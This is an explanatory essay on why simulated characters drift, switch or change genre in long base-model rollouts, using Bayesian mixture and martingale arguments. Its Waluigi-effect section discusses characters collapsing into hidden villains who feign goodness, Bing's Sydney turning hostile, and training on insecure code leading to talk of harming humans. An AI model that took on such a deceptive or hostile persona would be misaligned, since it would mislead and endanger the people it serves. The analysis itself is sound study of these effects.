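# Why simulated characters and narrators change in long base-model rollouts

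## What is a base-model rollout, and who is speaking in it?

A base model is a large language model that has gone through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict how existing text continues. The chatbots most people know have had a second stage, which makes them answer as a helpful assistant. A base model doesn't take on that role by default and simply continues the text it is given, whether that is the first page of a novel or half a forum thread, where it will also add new posters. The people in that text can be vivid and consistent for a page or two, but in a long enough run they may change. A voice may become less distinctive, a character may drop the plan she had been pursuing, or the story may stop and a review of it begin.

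### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes in *OlmPool* (2026) as word-sized fragments. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or an emoji. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, where $w_1 \dots w_n$ is the context, the text so far. Put crudely, the model estimates what would probably follow if the sequence came from the same source as the public text of the internet.

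During pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives real documents, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Because the text already exists, a bad guess about token 200 has no effect on token 201. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) concludes that pre-training therefore gives a model no incentive to represent the effects of its own output, or to recognise that output when it appears in the model's input.

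To generate text, software draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Repeating this produces a rollout. After a thousand steps from a fifty-token prompt, about 95% of the model's input is text it produced itself, and nothing in a base model's input marks that text as the model's own. If the prompt opens a story about a landlady and one sampled word makes her a widow, the model from then on continues a document about a widow, just as it would if a human author had made that choice.

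G. and Lindsey's measurements give some support to the idea that a base model treats its own text like any other text. They measured entropy, which is near zero when one next token takes almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The base version of OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model from Ai2, showed essentially no difference in entropy between its own text and text from other models. Post-trained versions of the same model had lower entropy on their own text, at first only inside the assistant's turns. Entropy is an indirect measure, so a base model could still carry some trace of authorship that doesn't affect it.

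Two settings affect how a rollout goes. The first is temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the software replaces each probability $p$ with $p^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature 1, it samples from the model's own probabilities. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 78 per cent and lowers the last to 2, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 47 and 19.

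The effect of temperature accumulates because every sampled token goes back into the context. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B continue web text, twenty times at each temperature. As the text went on, entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell at low temperatures, and rose at a high one. They did not track characters, but it is reasonable to guess that the landlady would start repeating herself at a low temperature and become incoherent at a high one.

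The second is the context window, the stretch of preceding text that the model can take into account. Olmo 3 has a window of 65,000 tokens, sixteen times that of its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Once a rollout outgrows the window, the software has to drop some of the text, usually the earliest, including the page that introduced the landlady. Problems can start well before that point. As Ai2 explains, most models are trained first on short sequences and then on longer documents to extend their windows, so a window's nominal length is a poor guide to how well the model uses all of it.

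Post-training is all training after pre-training, whether on examples, people's preferences or rewards. It uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and developers adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies suit them better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as refining one of the many characters that the base model could already produce. A result from a post-trained model may therefore not hold for a base model, and vice versa.

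### Whether anyone stands behind the character

The usual terms here come from "Simulators", a post that the pseudonymous writer janus published on the forum LessWrong in September 2022, when discussion centered on GPT-3. In janus's terms, the simulator is the model, considered as a rule for continuing text, and a simulacrum is a character or process that appears in the text as the rule runs.

The comparison is with physics, or with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns in that game, called gliders, travel across the grid. The glider moves and may crash; the rule does neither. In the same way a character in a rollout can want things, while the model that continues the story will carry on just as readily if she fails, dies or walks out of the scene. Asking whether GPT-3 "is an agent" mixes the two up. (The word "simulation" invites a misreading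 here. What moves forward step by step is the text. Nobody needs to suppose that the network contains a little running copy of the landlady's house.)

Shanahan and colleagues adopted this vocabulary and added role-play to it. In their simple account, a dialogue agent plays one character. In their subtler account, it keeps a "superposition", a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. This distribution narrows as the text goes on, but the agent never settles on one character.

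Shanahan and colleagues explain this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the system to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the system names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the system sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. So the system had not settled on an object at the start, and each answer had only ruled some out. They add that this is easy to fix by having the system record its object, for example in text hidden from the player. Their example involves ChatGPT, a post-trained system, and they give no counts, but the argument rests on the sampling loop, which base models also use.

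As with the object, a character's details are open until a sentence settles them. Two rollouts from the same page may differ on whether the landlady has ever been abroad. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) make this point about simulated survey subjects and chat partners. A handful of traits fits many people, so two runs that disagree about a further trait have landed on different people, and they don't count this as a model error. They advise writing any new trait into the context before going on, because nothing else will preserve it.

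The two accounts give similar but not identical answers to whether anyone stands behind the character. Janus thinks a player behind the character is an extra hypothesis without evidence. An agent that cared about predicting text well ought, given the chance, to steer towards text that is easy to predict, but pre-training never rewards that, since the model generates no rollouts during it. Janus's account contains only a rule and the things that obey it. Shanahan and colleagues keep the word "role-play", which implies a player, because it lets people go on talking about beliefs and desires as long as they attribute these to the character. They compare the system to a performer in improvised theatre, but they also say that the base model has no authentic voice of its own, that it is "role-play all the way down", and that there is "no-one at home".

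For base models, the two accounts differ mostly in which metaphor is less misleading, and under both there is no hidden person with an agenda. The disagreement matters more for post-trained models, where Shanahan and colleagues themselves doubt that the distinction between simulator and simulacrum holds. G. and Lindsey interpret their entropy results as a sign that post-training moves a model some way from simulating the Assistant towards being it.

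On either account, a character in a long base-model rollout exists only as far as the preceding text implies it, whereas a human actor who gets a line wrong still knows which part he is playing.

### Linda, David and their author

Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a short passage of fiction, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's post. She doesn't know that he has been seeking the same post for months. He puts his own ambitions first and writes a lukewarm reference, which leaves her with little chance.

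At least three things are in play, and it helps to keep them apart:

- The model is the network that assigns probabilities to tokens. It has no stake in who gets the job.
- The characters are Linda and David, and their states of mind differ. Linda believes she is asking a friend. David knows about the conflict, and his lukewarm letter makes sense only in the light of what he knows and wants.
- The implied author is whoever would have written such a passage. This person is aware of David's secret while Linda is not, wants the reader to be aware of it too, and has a certain kind of document in mind.

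The implied author is the easiest to overlook. To a human reader, the passage looks rather like a vignette from a management course. If it is one, the most likely next paragraph may be a set of discussion questions, and Linda and David will disappear from the text even though nothing has happened to them in the story. If the author is a novelist, Linda probably finds out in the next paragraph. "Latent speaker" is a convenient term for the unstated author or character, including their traits and state of mind, that the model infers from the text so far.

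Marks and colleagues say that generating this passage requires modelling the beliefs and desires of Linda, David and the author. That seems right in the sense that a good continuation has to be consistent with those beliefs and desires. But the passage is weak evidence about the network, because it is one short completion, picked for illustration, with a plot common in office fiction. Keeping Linda ignorant for forty pages would be a much harder test.

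### Five kinds of change

The changes in long rollouts fall roughly into five kinds. The examples in the table come from an imagined story in which a lodger describes, in the first person and past tense, his landlady Mrs Pell, who says little and has no medical training. In the fourth row, a person types the lodger's part and the model is supposed to write only Mrs Pell's.

| Kind of change | What happens | Invented specimen |
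|---|---|---|
| Drift | A character's voice, knowledge or goals change gradually. | Page 1: "Rent's Friday. No dogs." Page 12: "One has to consider, I feel, the emotional side of a tenancy." |
| Switch | One character or narrator suddenly replaces another. | "Rent's Friday," said Mrs Pell. "And as your surgeon I want you off that leg for a month." |
| Narrator slippage | Without any signal, the story changes its teller, viewpoint, grammatical person or tense. | I carried my case up to the back room and shut the door. He sits on the bed and wonders whether she has counted the spoons. |
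| Writing other speakers' turns | The model produces lines that belong to someone else in the conversation. | "Rent's Friday," said Mrs Pell. The lodger thanked her and said he would gladly pay double. |
| Genre shift | The text becomes a different kind of document. | "Rent's Friday," said Mrs Pell, and the stair light went out. Three stars: loved the landlady, but the ending felt rushed. |

The five categories overlap. Drift and switch differ only in pace, so a reader who sees just pages 1 and 12 can't tell which one happened in between. A switch of narrator is also an extreme case of slippage. None of the five is a fault in itself. Novels change narrators between chapters, people in good fiction change their minds, and plenty of web pages have a story with reviews underneath. A change looks wrong when the text gives no reason for it, and careful readers can disagree about whether it does.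 The fourth row is a fault only because it breaks an arrangement between a person and a piece of software about who writes what, and the base model was not part of that arrangement.

### Who still uses base models

Researchers worked with base models throughout 2025 and 2026, mostly ones whose weights anyone can download. Ai2's *Olmo 3* collection includes base versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, meant as a foundation for post-training. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), they come with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Checkpoints like these let G. and Lindsey compare one model before and after each stage of post-training. Other researchers use base models to simulate people. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulated surveys, samples life stories from base models in response to interview questions, then has a language model answer the survey as the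 person in the story. Kang and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 to predict what a human speaker would say next, and found that the base versions were more accurate than the post-trained ones. They also report that the base models sometimes leave the conversation's domain, and that a simulated speaker's intentions decay over long contexts.

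## Why would a text predictor change who is speaking?

A base model has to predict the next word without knowing who wrote the preceding text. The first page of Mrs Pell's story could be by a comic novelist, a student on a writing course or someone who posts ghost stories in instalments, and each would continue it differently. The best prediction is an average over what all the possible authors might write next, weighted by how likely each author is. Much of what readers see as a change of speaker comes from this averaging.

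### A mixture of speakers

Kang and colleagues write the average as

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is the next utterance and $z$ is a latent speaker. The term $p(z \mid c)$ is the weight on that speaker given the text, and $p(u \mid c, z)$ is the chance that this speaker would say $u$. The integral adds up the product of the two over every possible speaker. With two candidates, it is a sum of two terms.

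The formula primarily describes human text. A corpus contains the words of many people in many moods but seldom records the moods, so anyone trying to predict the text faces this mixture. The formula also bears on the model because training lowers a loss called cross-entropy, which brings the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in the corpus. With representative data and perfect training, the two would match. No real model achieves this, although in Kang and colleagues' tests the base models predicted human replies about as well as their own.

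This doesn't require the network to contain a list of speakers with a number beside each. Jacob Andreas made a stronger claim about the network's internals in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argued that a model trained on the text of many authors comes to represent the likely author's beliefs and goals. Kang and colleagues adopt his view as a premise.

They also say that after post-training, the personality part of $z$ hardly depends on $c$, so the text may change what the speaker is trying to do, but the voice stays the Assistant's. The rest of this argument therefore concerns base models, except where a result comes from another kind of model.

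### What a short description leaves open

The number of people who fit a description doubles with each yes-or-no fact it leaves open. If a prompt leaves open ten facts about Mrs Pell, such as whether she is a widow, has lived abroad or can read music, it fits 1,024 possible women. If each fact is an independent toss-up, about one in a thousand pairs of rollouts long enough to settle all ten will agree on every one.

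If a word sampled in one run makes her a widow, the mixture in that run then gives no weight to versions of her who aren't widowed, while the mixture in the other run still includes them. A longer description helps because each sentence rules out more candidates, and Kang and colleagues recommend long life stories to narrow the mixture to roughly one person.

Extra description can also backfire, because the model treats it as evidence about the author as well as the character. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, gives the example of a prompt about Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and is perfectly honest. Nobody writes that in a truthful account, so the text is probably fiction, and probably bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make mistakes to serve the plot. The description therefore raises the weight on a Jane who gets things wrong. Opening the prompt with a promise that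 the story is completely true doesn't help, because the promise is part of the same text. Nardo argues for this effect without measuring it, but it follows directly from the formula if the corpus contains that much bad fiction.

### One telltale word

Suppose the first page doesn't mention Mrs Pell's past, and she could be either of two speakers. Speaker A, an ordinary landlady, has weight 0.9. Speaker B, a retired army surgeon who keeps quiet about it, has weight 0.1. Each line Mrs Pell speaks contains a clinical word such as "suture" with probability 0.02 if she is A and 0.2 if she is B.

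The chance of a clinical word in her next line is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.038. If the word appears, Bayes' rule lowers the weight on A from 0.9 to A's share of that total, which is 0.018/0.038, or 0.47. If it appears again in the following line, the weight on A falls to 0.08. If it doesn't appear in the first line, the weight on A rises to 0.882/0.962, or 0.917.

The first "suture" raises the chance of another clinical word in the next line from 0.038 to 0.115, even though nearly half of all such first occurrences come from A, who may just be sewing up a cushion. After two clinical words, the rollout has a surgeon in it. On the mixture account, both women were possible given the earlier text, and a fairly unlikely word made one of them much more likely, though to a reader it looks as if one woman has replaced the other.

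A clinical word is much stronger evidence than a line without one. The odds in favor of A start at nine to one. Each clinical word divides them by ten, while each line without one multiplies them by only 1.225, so it takes more than eleven such lines to offset a single "suture".

### Why the average stays where it was

It would be natural to conclude that rollouts must slide towards the surgeon, given how hard her evidence hits. They don't, because the strong evidence is also rare. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.038 × 0.474 + 0.962 × 0.917 = 0.9, exactly the starting weight. The same thing happens over two lines:

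| Clinical words in two lines | Chance | Weight on A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 0.931 |
| One | 6.7% | 0.524 |
| Two | 0.4% | 0.083 |

These also average 0.9. The general proof takes one line. Write $p(z)$ for the present weight on speaker $z$, $p(w \mid z)$ for the probability that $z$ produces the word $w$ next, and $p(w)$ for the mixture's probability of $w$. After $w$, the weight becomes $p(z)\,p(w \mid z)/p(w)$. A word turns up with probability $p(w)$, so the expected weight is

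$$\sum_w p(w)\,\frac{p(z)\,p(w \mid z)}{p(w)} = p(z) \sum_w p(w \mid z) = p(z)$$

because $p(w)$ cancels and each speaker's probabilities sum to one. The proof needs three conditions. The model's probabilities must be exact, the software must sample at temperature 1 so that words turn up as often as the model's probabilities imply, and the hidden speaker must stay the same person throughout.

This makes each weight a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined to the range from 0 to 1, as a weight is, settles at a fixed value in the long run. If the two speakers write differently enough, that value is 0 or 1. In the example, twenty lines are enough to bring the weight close to one or the other. After twenty lines without a clinical word, the odds are about 520 to one for A. After twenty lines with four clinical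 words, the average number for B, the odds are about 43 to one for B.

So the weight in each rollout concentrates on one speaker, while the shares across rollouts match the starting weights: nine in ten end with the landlady and one in ten with the surgeon. Two rollouts from the same page will end with different women 18 per cent of the time. The same result means that the surgeon's weight can reach one half in at most a fifth of all rollouts, since otherwise its average would exceed 0.1.

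Sampling word by word from an exact predictor gives the same results as picking a random real document that begins with this page and reading on. Exact rollouts would therefore change their speakers as often as those documents do. If Mrs Pell grows wordier by page 12 in most of several hundred runs, and nothing on page 1 suggested she would, one of the three conditions has failed.

### What can move the average

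Real texts often break the third condition by changing speakers. Novels switch narrators, and forum threads pass from one poster to the next. Suppose that in a certain kind of text, the speaker has a 2 per cent chance per page of being permanently replaced. By page 35, there is about an even chance that the original speaker is gone. An exact predictor would reproduce those odds. The person running the rollout may well call this a fault because they wanted one character to last longer than characters usually do.

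Models also make errors. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a close relative of the constant-average result on data whose order carries no information, such as the outcomes of patients in a drug trial. In its example, a hypothetical company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The company could ask the model about the next patient directly. It could also have the model invent some other patients, feed them back in before asking about this one, and average the answers over many repetitions. The two answers should match, because the invented patients contain no new information.

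In their three experiments, on synthetic data with a known source, the match held for short generated sequences, but the predictions drifted in longer ones. They report violations for models from the Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. They call the effect "introspective hallucinations" because the model's own output is the only thing that changes its predictions, on average.

That is the clearest available evidence that a model's own samples can push it in a consistent direction. It applies only indirectly to fiction, though, because GPT-4 is a post-trained model, all the models are now old, and strings of simple outcomes have no characters. In prose the order of words matters, so the test can't be applied to the words themselves, but it could be applied to a fixed fact about a speaker, such as whether Mrs Pell once trained as a surgeon. One would measure the probability the model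 gives this fact after page 1, have the model write the next ten pages several hundred times, measure the probability again after each continuation, and average the results. For an exact predictor, the average would equal the first probability, as long as the story can't change her past. A gap between the two would be drift in the strict sense.

The second condition fails whenever the software alters the sampling. At temperatures below 1, for example, words no longer appear as often as the model's probabilities imply, so the $p(w)$ terms no longer cancel.

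The last cause is lost context. In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, also from 2023, Nardo points out that people who watch a rollout notice the tokens that arrive and forget the ones that drop out of a full context window. Nardo's example is a page of 2,048 zeros, which fills GPT-3's window. The most likely next token is another zero. Even after 5,000 zeros, the model's input is still the same 2,048 zeros, so only an unlikely draw can end the run.

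When tokens drop out of the context window, the model loses the evidence they carried about who is speaking. Suppose, in the example of the retired surgeon, that the window holds only the last ten of Mrs Pell's lines and that the model always starts from nine to one in favour of the landlady. However firmly the rollout had settled on the surgeon, sooner or later she will go ten lines without a clinical word (about an 11 per cent chance in any given ten). The surgeon's weight is then 1.4 per cent, and the rollout carries on with a landlady. Losing the first page matters too. If that page described an unusual woman, the weights move back towards whichever speaker is most common in text like the lines that remain. Speakers would therefore tend to become more ordinary.

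### The Waluigi effect

The best-known claim that rollouts drift in a particular direction is that characters turn into their opposites. Nardo's Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games, is that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. Nardo also conjectures that the opposite characters are attractors, so that a long enough conversation ends up with one. The later post *thoughts on the waluigi effect* names this the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture and usefully separates it from the effect, since someone can accept the effect and reject the conjecture.

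In an example from Nardo, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. A reader who found this on page 1 of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and lives under a regime that forbids them. One reason to expect this kind of reversal is that rules tend to appear where people break them. For example, talk of pink elephants is more likely on a forum page whose banner forbids it. Another reason is that once a text has established which traits matter about a character, reversing each one takes very little extra information. Stories also often set their heroes against characters with the opposite traits, as *101 Dalmatians* does with a dog-loving couple and Cruella de Vil.

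This account of the opposite's starting weight seems reasonable, but the argument for collapse concerns what happens later. At every token there is some chance that Bob says he likes croissants. A true croissant hater would never say that, so the line would reduce his weight to zero permanently. Nothing Bob could do would rule out the secret croissant lover, who is pretending and may do anything a sincere hater does. Nardo concludes that the simulation must eventually collapse to the pretender.

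The landlady example has this structure, with the surgeon as the pretender, and its average doesn't move. A pretender slips now and then, so every line without a slip is slight evidence against him, even though it can't rule him out. A commenter under Nardo's post gave an example in which Luigi always outputs the letter A, Waluigi outputs A or B with equal chance, and each starts at 50 per cent. Every A then doubles the odds on Luigi, and the chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50 per cent but never exceeds it. In general, a villain with a starting weight of 10 per cent can take over in no more than 10 per cent of rollouts.

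Nardo replied that the critic might be right about the maths, but made a narrower point. The sincere character's weight grows slowly and reversibly, while the villain's can jump to 100 per cent in a single token and stay there. This is true, but it follows from the constant average, because rare large moves in one direction have to balance frequent small ones in the other. It doesn't show where most rollouts end.

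Other commenters gave the better defence, which relies on the limited context window. With a window of ten tokens, the weight on Waluigi in the toy example can never fall below 1 in 1,025, however long he behaves. If he outputs only B after revealing himself, every rollout must eventually get stuck producing B. *Remarks 1–18* contains a similar formal model with a friendly token and an unfriendly one, and in the long run its page contains only unfriendly tokens.

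Collapse can take a very long time. In the ten-token example, it takes some 1,400 further tokens to reach an even chance of collapse. With a hundred-token window, the villain's weight is so small that collapse would never happen in practice. Nardo has more or less argued that training removes villains who slip often and leaves only those who hide well. Suppose a villain gives himself away once in 100,000 tokens and starts with the same weight as the sincere character. A 65,000-token window full of good behaviour cuts his weight only to 34 per cent, so forgetting matters. But he slips so rarely that an even chance of unmasking him still takes about 200,000 more tokens, and in 5,000-token rollouts he would give himself away in about two runs out of a hundred. Forgetting alone therefore can't produce a quick and common collapse with either kind of villain.

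Another objection to the calculation, from the same thread, is a better defense of the conjecture. The calculation gives some weight to a character who stays good forever, and one commenter asked why a model of internet text should contain any such character. If heroes in stories usually turn out to be traitors when the story runs long enough, the sincere Bob had almost no weight to begin with, and an exact predictor will eventually reveal him as a traitor. In that case the collapse reflects a habit of human storytellers, and it should appear far more in thrillers than in interview transcripts. Commenters disagreed about whether stories work this way. One thought good characters turn bad much more often than the reverse, while another observed that authors who plan a twist leave clues, so pages without clues should count as evidence against one. These patterns could be counted in a corpus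 of novels.

Nardo's evidence was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. In a collection of its bad conversations, it turned rude and never became polite again. But people had collected these conversations because they went wrong. Once a speaker has been openly hostile, a mixture puts most of its weight on hostile speakers, so both sides expect the hostility to last. Deciding between them would require knowing the share of all long conversations that turned hostile, which a collection of failures can't show. One commenter, who had never seen a collapse, suspected that the short examples in circulation were cherry-picked, while another recalled collapses coming sooner than a limited context window would explain. Nardo has since conceded that the change isn't inevitable, and in *Remarks 1–18* that villains are neither the only traps nor the most likely ones. A model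 that keeps repeating "the dog and the dog and" is in a much more common kind of trap.

Later evidence supports the effect more than the conjecture. Marks and colleagues survey experiments in which further training on one narrow habit changed a model's whole character. Training on insecure code led to talk of harming humans, and training on archaic names for birds led a model to state that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results as reweighting, in which training raises the weight on the sort of person who would write such code or who lives in the nineteenth century. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad change doesn't occur, because the code is no longer evidence of bad intent.

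The same should hold for Mrs Pell, whose "suture" means little if the lodger has just asked her to read out a letter from the hospital. These experiments show that one piece of evidence can be enough to bring in a whole different person. But because they changed a model's parameters and concern the Assistant, they don't support the idea that an untouched rollout would make the same change by itself.

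### Do transformers keep track of such weights?

So far the weights have been a way to describe predictions. Researchers have also tested whether a network computes anything like them, using sources simple enough to analyse completely. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between a few hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens would hold a set of weights over the states and update it after each token, as in the landlady example.

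With three hidden states, every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle, where a corner means certainty about one state. For one of their sources, the points that an ideal observer visits form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the ideal observer's weights, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. Although the network was trained only to predict the next token, its activations carried information about the entire future of the sequence, including distinctions that affect only later tokens. The speaker's identity is often such a distinction, since a landlady and a surgeon may both start with "good morning" and then say different things.

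Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, which examines how the updating happens, mainly in single-layer networks. An ideal observer works through the tokens in order, and each update depends on the one before. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier positions, handles those positions in parallel. They found that the first attention layer therefore computes a constrained, partial version of the ideal update, and that later layers refine it. If this carries over to large models, it could be one source of the model error in the previous list, but that is a guess.

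These networks are base models in the sense used here, since they weren't trained as assistants, but they are tiny compared with a model that can write a novel. The experimenters also knew the source's hidden states because they had built it, whereas no one has a true list of the speakers behind the text of the internet. In the discussion under his Waluigi post, Nardo concedes that a language model's predictions can be split into characters in more than one way. A Mrs Pell who refuses half of all requests could be one changeable woman, or an even mixture of one who always refuses and one who never does. Both give the same prediction for a single request, but their predictions differ from the second request on, because the mixture sticks with its first answer. Falck and colleagues make the general point for yes-or-no data, where single predictions can't distinguish the two cases but whole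 sampled sequences can. Stories don't repeat the same request so neatly, so "speaker A at 0.9" remains partly the analyst's choice of description.

The evidence from inside large models is about traits. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found internal features that are strongly active on pre-training text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Injecting one of these features into the activations of a post-trained model made the Assistant show the matching trait. Such features also tend to keep their meaning between a base model and its post-trained version. So a large network represents something like the $z$ in the formula and uses it to write the next line. Measuring how much weight the network gives each candidate for Mrs Pell would take much more than this.

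## How does the model's own output change the character?

A base model's output becomes its input, so a word sampled by chance counts as evidence about the speaker as much as a word from the prompt. Because of this feedback, called self-conditioning, Mrs Pell's first "suture" roughly tripled the chance of another clinical word in her next line.

For an exact predictor sampled at temperature 1, the changes its own output makes to a character average out over many rollouts. The character can still change in any single rollout, and changing the sampling settings shifts the average.

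### How much damage one slip does

Suppose, for illustration, that each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of not fitting the character. A 2,000-token rollout would then contain two such tokens on average. The chance that it contains none is $0.999^{2000}$, or about 14 per cent, so about 86 per cent of rollouts would contain at least one.

The sum assumes that every token carries the same risk and that slips are independent, and neither is likely. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticises the same sum as a forecast of errors in long answers. It separates a small number $k$ of key tokens from the rest, which grammar and context almost dictate, and estimates the chance of an error-free text of $n$ tokens as

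$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where the two $e$ terms are the error rates for key and other tokens. If only 20 of the 2,000 tokens matter, each goes wrong 1 per cent of the time and the rest are safe, the chance of a slip is 18 per cent. Self-conditioning undermines the other assumption, because one slip makes the next likelier. Slips should therefore cluster, with more rollouts that have none and more that have many.

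The effect of a single out-of-character word depends mostly on how probable the other speaker already was. For example, a surgeon might be ten times as likely as a landlady to say "suture". If the first page leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that the narrator is a surgeon rather than a landlady, the word raises it to about 1 in 1,000, and the model continues with a landlady who sews. If the chance was already 1 in 10, the same word makes the surgeon slightly more likely than the landlady.

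The effect of a slip also depends on whether it is a word or a claim. An odd word can be explained away, but after "as your surgeon", Mrs Pell has to be a surgeon, lying or joking. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this distinction. If the output must match a target text word for word, no wrong token can be recovered from, but if only the meaning must match, a slip can't be recovered from only once the text has settled on a meaning from which the intended one can't be reached.

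Models can also repair a slip as they write. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and let it continue. The model corrected the error in 27 per cent of the continuations. In others it ignored the error and still got the right answer, or used it and got a wrong one. But repair seems to be harder than damage. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the experimenters changed how many of a model's own earlier answers were correct. Making earlier answers wrong lowered the accuracy of later ones more than making them right raised it. Both experiments used questions with correct answers, so they are good evidence that models build on their own mistakes but little evidence of how fast a fictional character would go wrong.

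### The landlady at temperature 0.5

At temperature 0.5 the software squares each probability and rescales. If Mrs Pell's next line is a single choice between containing a clinical word and not containing one, the chance of the word becomes

$$\frac{0.038^2}{0.038^2 + 0.962^2} \approx 0.0016$$

so it falls from 3.8 per cent to about 0.16 per cent. The model's reading of the result doesn't change. A line with a clinical word still leaves a weight of 0.47 on the landlady, and a line without one leaves 0.917. The expected weight on her after one line is therefore 0.0016 × 0.474 + 0.9984 × 0.917, or about 0.916, where at temperature 1 it was exactly 0.90.

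The change from one line is small, but the next line adds to it. At temperature 1, about 40 per cent of rollouts contain a clinical word in the first twenty lines. At 0.5, only about 1.4 per cent do, and the surgeon, who should turn up in one rollout in ten, practically never appears. The shortage of clinical words affects the model's predictions as if it were evidence about Mrs Pell, although the lower temperature caused it. A temperature of 2 has the opposite effect, raising the clinical word's chance to 17 per cent and lowering the landlady's expected weight to 0.84.

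Low temperature thus favours the character who speaks most predictably. From this starting point, that is also the likeliest character, but it isn't always. In a rollout that has already settled on the surgeon, with odds of 43 to one in her favour, she should use a clinical word in about one line in five. At temperature 0.5 she uses one in about one line in eighteen, which looks more like a landlady's speech than a surgeon's. By a rough calculation, the odds return to even after some forty lines. A character established by the text can lose what made her distinctive because the software keeps choosing her most ordinary words.

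The size of the effect depends on treating a whole line as one choice, but models sample one token at a time. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 25 nouns, including "suture", a temperature of 0.5 leaves the chance of "suture" at 1 in 25. Lowering the temperature has a strong effect only where an obvious continuation competes with a telltale one.

Many systems also truncate the distribution, commonly with top-p (or nucleus) sampling. This keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, often 0.9, and discards the rest. In the simplified example, a line without a clinical word has a probability of 0.962, which passes the threshold alone. The surgeon can then never use a clinical word, and after twenty lines the odds in every rollout are 520 to one in favor of the landlady. So a rollout reported as run "at temperature 1" may not have been sampled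 neutrally. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9 and described these as standard settings.

### Why entropy falls or rises with length

G. and Lindsey found a similar effect in a large base model when they varied the temperature. Entropy stayed flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at higher ones.

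One tested explanation uses the surprise of a token, which is $-\ln p$ if the model gave the token probability $p$. Entropy is the average surprise of tokens sampled at the model's own probabilities. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.90. At temperature 0.5 the average surprise of the sampled token is only 0.69, and at temperature 2 it is 1.09. So a low temperature keeps feeding the model text that is, on average, less surprising than its own predictions imply.

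To find out whether this changes the next prediction, G. and Lindsey took fifty passages of web text, added one token to each from various ranks of the model's own distribution, and measured the entropy at the following position. The results roughly fitted

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

where $H$ is the entropy before the added token, $S$ is that token's surprise and $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy. In the base model $\beta$ was close to zero, so entropy moved only after tokens that were more or less surprising than average. This explains the flat line at temperature 1, where the excess $S-H$ averages zero. (A post-trained model writing as the Assistant behaves differently, with entropy falling even after a token of ordinary surprise.)

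Falling entropy is consistent with a mixture narrowing to one plain speaker, but also with a vivid speaker whose habits the model has learned to predict. The experiment does show that a base model's predictions depend on how predictable its own recent text was, and the landlady calculation relies on this feedback.

### Repetition loops

At its extreme, self-conditioning produces a rollout that repeats one line until the software stops it, leaving no character to drift. Ari Holtzman and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2019. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) recounts that they showed low-temperature sampling and searching for the most probable text can give generic and repetitive results. They proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy.

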